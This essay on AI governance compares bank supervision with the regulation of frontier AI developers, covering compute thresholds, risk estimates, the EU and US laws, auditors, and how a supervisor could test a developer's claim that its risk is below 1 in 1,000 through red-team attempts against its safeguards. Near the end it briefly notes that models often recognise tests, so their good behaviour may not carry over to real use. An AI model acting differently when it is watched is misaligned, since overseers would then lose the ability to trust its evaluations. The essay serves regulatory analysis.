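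METR had much more non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research, the possibility that AI will speed up AI development so much that people lose track of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Informed people with similar evidence could therefore agree on the risk rating but disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

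METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave METR access to the model and some information, and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain (METR, 2026).

### What the rules ask for

Lawmakers have mostly asked developers to assess severe risks without prescribing how to measure them. The main demands fall into three kinds:

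| Text | Demand | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Stricter duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations | Simple proxy |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Estimate, with no unit or method |
| EU AI Act | Test models, protect them from theft, report serious incidents | Procedure |
| EU code of practice | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers | Estimate |
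| EU code of practice | Set risk tiers in advance, send regulators a report on each model, use outside evaluators | Procedure |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Fullest duties for developers with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | Simple proxy |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Assess catastrophic risk | Estimate, by the developer's own method |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Procedure |
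| White House accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor, control standards, board committee | Procedure |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Procedure |

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine their developers since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It covers four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. The code comes closest to requiring a measurement, but a developer can satisfy it with either a word such as "moderate" or a percentage and an amount in euros.

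California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident but does not specify a numerical probability. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose such a risk. Developers must normally report a serious safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but allows only 72 hours for most reports. Its oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

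Computing power plays a more limited role in these laws than gross income did in bank capital rules. It determines which developers have duties, not how much they must do or pay. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a model's adjustable values) for each token (word fragment) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the European threshold and well below the American one.

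Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, and regulators can check it without understanding the model. But compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2030 with about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below both thresholds. The Commission can reduce this problem by using other grounds, such as abilities or number of users, to designate models trained with less compute.

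The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains no threshold or request for an estimate. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess whether they work, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. As Mascellino notes, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

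In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee reviews by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will also hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so until then an auditor can report what controls exist but has no agreed minimum to judge them against.

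The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, much as examiners work inside banks. It was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts can assess damage after it happens, so liability doesn't depend on forecasts, but a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

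## How far the banking experience applies to AI developers

AI laws rely on estimates, proxies and procedures, all of which bank supervisors have tried. Work that applies banking ideas to AI mostly borrows banking's institutions, such as examiners and internal auditors, and much of it comes from one research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Harker, who thinks examiners already have a good template, writes about banks that use AI, not the companies that build it. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, also writes about banks, so applying his arguments to AI developers is an inference, as is applying most of the lessons from the AMA.

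### Legal duties that depend on an estimate

Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why bank rules seldom limit risk directly. A supervisor cannot observe a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency can measure a factory's pollution, so it could not enforce a rule that capped that risk at 1%. The AMA came close to being such a rule. Supervisors could not check the figure that a bank's model produced, and the bank had a reason to keep it low. An AI law that based developers' duties on their own estimates of catastrophic risk would have both faults.

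In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach a similar conclusion from other industries. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which specify abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Risk thresholds are the better guide in principle because they concern the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a risk threshold may tempt developers to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

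Suppose a regulator will let a model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Suppose also that experts think 1,000 people a year might try, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the yearly chance without AI is about 1 in 1,000. If a model that can diagnose failed experiments would triple each person's chance, it would add 2 in 1,000. The regulator could make that ability the capability threshold and require safeguards that remove at least half of the added risk. Outsiders can test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The regulator uses the shaky risk estimate only to set the threshold, and no developer can adjust it before a launch. But if the experts are wrong about the number of attackers, the threshold will be wrong for every developer.

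Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can calculate the figure from tests of its parts. If a plane has two independent systems and each fails once in about 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a billion. AI developers have no comparable record of how often their safeguards fail, and a single prompt may defeat several of them at once.

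A poor estimate can still be useful. Ames and colleagues thought that US rules tied capital to models more rigidly for operational risk than for any other risk, and they wanted to loosen that tie while keeping the models. The AMA had at least made banks record their losses. A developer that writes down a probability must also state which attackers, safeguards and models it considered, and a reader can then dispute each assumption. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalise accepting whatever risk its new model poses.

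These are good reasons to ask for estimates, but legal duties need not depend on the results. Under the 2026 US capital proposal, banks would keep reporting losses that no longer affect their capital requirements. A law could likewise require developers to publish an estimate, with a range and their reasoning, but base their duties on something else. Developers would still prefer a low estimate, since a high one would bring bad publicity, but they would have less to gain from it than if it determined whether they could release a product.

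### What a crude proxy can do

When regulators cannot observe risk, they have to use a substitute they can observe, such as a bank's capital, and companies then adjust to the substitute. Tarullo gives the example of credit lines, which are promises to lend on request. The first Basel rules required capital for lines of more than a year but not for shorter ones. A €100 million line required €4 million of capital if it ran for 13 months and none if it ran for 364 days, and banks wrote a high percentage of their lines for just under a year. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has since heard that some banks offer formally uncommitted lines with an informal assurance that they will lend.

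A developer could respond to a threshold on training compute in much the same way, for instance by training a smaller model and giving it more computing power when it answers questions. But the incentive is weaker, because a bank saved capital on every credit line it shortened, whereas a developer benefits under the rule only if it gets below the threshold. Staying below it would put a company competing to build the best model at a serious disadvantage. Gaming is more likely among developers whose models would otherwise be just above the threshold.

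The objection that proxies ignore good controls also depends on how the proxy is used. In countries that disregard past losses, the Basel formula requires a careful bank to hold as much capital as a careless one with the same business indicator. A compute threshold avoids this problem if it only determines which developers a regulator examines, because the regulator can take their controls into account afterwards. Koessler and colleagues, who consider compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", recommend this limited role.

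A proxy can also miss the risk that matters most. According to Tarullo, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. The rules let a bank of its size exclude unrealised bond losses from regulatory capital, so SVB appeared to be well above the minimum. The share of deposits that were uninsured would have been an equally simple measure and more revealing. It was 94% at SVB, compared with about 45% across the industry.

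Bank regulators use several crude measures, which gives them some protection against the flaws in any one of them. One is the leverage ratio, which requires as much capital against a government bond as against an unsecured loan to a start-up. Most regulators think it too blunt to be the main rule but useful as a backup, in case supposedly safe assets turn out to be risky. An AI regulator could similarly combine compute with the number of users and the amount of work a model does without supervision, so that it would still notice a small model that runs thousands of companies' payments.

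### Procedures and the people who challenge them

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests that AI companies adopt a division of responsibility common in banking. The first line, researchers and product managers, is responsible for the risks of what it builds. The second, risk and compliance staff, supports and challenges the first. The third, internal auditors, checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board, independently of senior managers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line, which could also receive reports from whistleblowers. A good internal auditor might have found out much sooner that Anthropic's filters to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors.

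The banking evidence for this arrangement is thin. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence is a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, which covers internal audit alone. Managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than other managers did, which might mean only that audits reassure people. Critics whom Schuett cites warn that second-line staff may lack the skills to challenge the first line and may see only what it chooses to show them. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the ability of individual auditors.

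Tarullo finds that SVB's supervisors concentrated almost entirely on how the bank managed liquidity risk and paid little attention to its actual liquidity, which was deteriorating. He thinks this can happen again because senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner has judged a bank well, so they prescribe the steps that examiners take. This discourages the independent judgement that supervision needs. Examiners may then make unnecessary demands of a bank and miss its main weakness. AI regulators could make the same mistake, since it is easier to check that a developer has a safety framework than to test its models.

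Effective challenge also requires someone who understands the model. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) compares conventional models to mechanical watches with interlocking gears, and generative AI to a black box whose weaknesses people find by "red teaming", or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. GARP (2026), the website of an association of risk managers, notes that SR 11-7 gave little guidance on how well reviewers must be able to explain a complex model. Reviewers of AI will have to rely more on red teaming and less on studying a model's design.

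Another weakness of guidance is that agencies can withdraw it, as they did when they replaced SR 11-7 with a text that excludes generative AI. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act defines "rule" broadly, so this conclusion did not make the guidance binding on banks, and it did not stop the agencies from replacing it.

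Tarullo warns that agency leaders can also weaken supervision without changing any text, which he calls "stealth deregulation". Banks complain when supervisors are too strict, but outsiders rarely know when supervisors are too lenient. In good times, few people want stricter supervision. In 2006, members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance on commercial property lending because they feared it would slow growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many of them with large losses on such loans. AI regulators may face similar pressure, since AI's users benefit now and the severe harms are still hypothetical.

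California and New York have avoided part of this problem by putting developers' procedures into statute, so no agency can cancel them with a letter. A regulator could still neglect to enforce them. But developers must publish a safety framework, so outsiders can compare the framework with what the developer does and complain if the regulator ignores a breach.

### Examiners for AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes going beyond written procedures, with supervisors who can read a developer's documents, observe its meetings, question its staff and use their discretion to act on what they learn. The law would require a company to accept supervision before training a model with more than a certain amount of compute. Supervisors could then spread good practices, demand changes or delay a release. The proposal uses compute, a crude proxy, to determine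 who must accept supervision, and leaves what each developer should do to supervisors' judgement. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervision should be used only in fields where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, and that frontier AI is one of them. Tarullo's account of banking offers some support, because he thinks supervision is useful for new products that regulators do not yet know well enough to write numerical rules for.

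Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, extend their remit, defer to an industry that pays far better, or become a target for hackers. Tarullo is not convinced by the simplest theory of capture, that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job, because banks may prefer to hire rigorous people. He is more worried about supervisors' expertise. When Signature Bank failed shortly after SVB, the FDIC's own review found that the agency had struggled to fill the bank's supervisory team, which lacked suitable skills. Signature was a mid-sized bank in a long-established industry. A new AI agency would have to recruit from a smaller pool and compete for staff with the developers it supervised.

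### Where the comparison breaks down

Capital can absorb a bank's losses even if nobody measured the risk well, so the Basel Committee could drop the AMA's estimates and still have a useful requirement. Money cannot make up for deaths in a pandemic, so a crude capital formula would be less useful to an AI regulator, which has to prevent harm or contain it early. The closest equivalents to capital are probably safety margins, such as releasing a model to a few customers first or being able to withdraw it within hours.

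Banks and AI developers also differ in who suffers the worst harm. In May the Federal Reserve (2026) said its priority was matters that lead to a bank's failure. That makes sense for banks, because much of supervisors' work is meant to prevent such failures. An AI developer, however, could contribute to a catastrophe and remain profitable. AI regulators should therefore not copy the new US standard for criticising banks, which is based mainly on material harm to the bank's own finances.

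Banks have much better data than AI developers. Even so, ORX's roughly 350,000 recorded losses were too few to estimate the 99.9% quantile reliably, so the case against binding estimates is stronger for AI than it was for banks. Developers do have the advantage of being able to test the same model in a million invented situations, which no bank can do with its traders. But models often recognise tests, so their good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, which weakens outcomes analysis.

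Bank examiners have legal access to banks, so they could cover AI in their routine examinations without a new law. Outside reviewers of AI developers usually depend on agreements with the companies, and METR accepted one that let Anthropic veto publication.

Bank supervisors needed suitable powers as well as access. Tarullo recounts that in the nineteenth century the OCC could do little to an imprudent national bank except close it, and only if the bank had also broken the law. Closing a bank deprived its customers of credit, so the OCC often held back. In 1966 Congress let the banking agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. An AI regulator that could only ban a model or leave it alone would face the same dilemma once millions of people depended on that model.

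AI models change within months, whereas SR 11-7 recommended reviewing a bank's models at least once a year. GARP suggests adding continuous monitoring and controls on how people use a model. Nobody can fully validate a model whose behaviour evolves after deployment, as a second American Banker article argues. Bank supervisors faced a milder version of this problem with fast-changing trading positions, and chose to test one-day estimates of risk. An AI regulator could similarly accept a safety claim only for a particular version of a model, and ask for a new claim after any major update.

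### A claim of less than 1 in 1,000

Suppose a developer tells its supervisor that the chance of its models contributing to a severe event in the coming year, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, is below 1 in 1,000. This is the AMA's standard applied to AI, and the supervisor cannot check it by waiting. It can ask how the developer reached the number. Suppose the developer multiplied three estimates:

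| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model for an attack this year | 1 in 10 |
| The safeguards fail to stop the group | 1 in 10 |
| The model's help then makes the attack succeed | 1 in 20 |
| All three | 1 in 2,000 |

If each estimate is too low by a factor of two, the overall chance is 1 in 250. The steps may also be connected, because a group that could carry out such an attack is probably better than most at getting round safeguards. If the safeguards fail against such a group half the time, and the model's help then leads to success 1 time in 5, the overall chance is 1 in 100, ten times the claimed limit.

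The supervisor can test the second estimate by having an outside team make 100 serious attempts to get past the safeguards. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10, the team should succeed about 10 times, and it has only a 2% chance of succeeding 17 times or more. If the true rate is 1 in 4, that chance is 98%. The test might take a few weeks, and the supervisor doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe. The test is fair only if the attempts are varied and the team is as skilled as a real attacker.

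Nobody can test the first estimate this way, and the developer is badly placed to make it. Intelligence agencies may know more than the developer about who is trying to build weapons. The supervisor could give every developer the same figure, much as Ames and colleagues wanted regulators to set the shape of the tail for all banks. Both approaches have the same drawback, which is that everyone would share any mistake.

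The supervisor could also ask for evidence that does not depend on any probability:

| Request | Signs of a problem |
|---|---|
| A list of the models and uses that the claim covers | It leaves out a stronger model that the developer's own staff already use |
| Results from the old and new methods whenever the assessment method changes | The risk rating fell only because the method changed |
| Examples of releases that reviewers delayed or altered | Nobody can name one |
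| Logs that show when the safeguards were running | There are gaps that nobody had noticed |
| A timed drill in which staff withdraw the model | It takes days, or customers have their own copies |
| Test results that would make the developer restrict the model | The developer has not set any |

No AI law prescribes this set of requests, which adapts SR 11-7's advice on validation and effective challenge. The first request matters because models change quickly. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a claim about the coming year covers several models that do not exist yet. The second request would have exposed the model changes at JPMorgan and SVB.

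Poor answers would not prove a catastrophe was likely. If the supervisor needed such proof before acting, it could repeat the delay at SVB, where examiners kept gathering evidence while the danger grew. The supervisor could instead agree with the developer in advance on what would trigger action. For example, if the outside team got past the safeguards 17 times or more, the developer would limit the model to vetted customers until it had repaired the safeguards and passed a new test. About 1 in 50 developers whose safeguards actually fail only 1 time in 10 would be restricted needlessly, but they could probably end the restriction within weeks by passing the new test.
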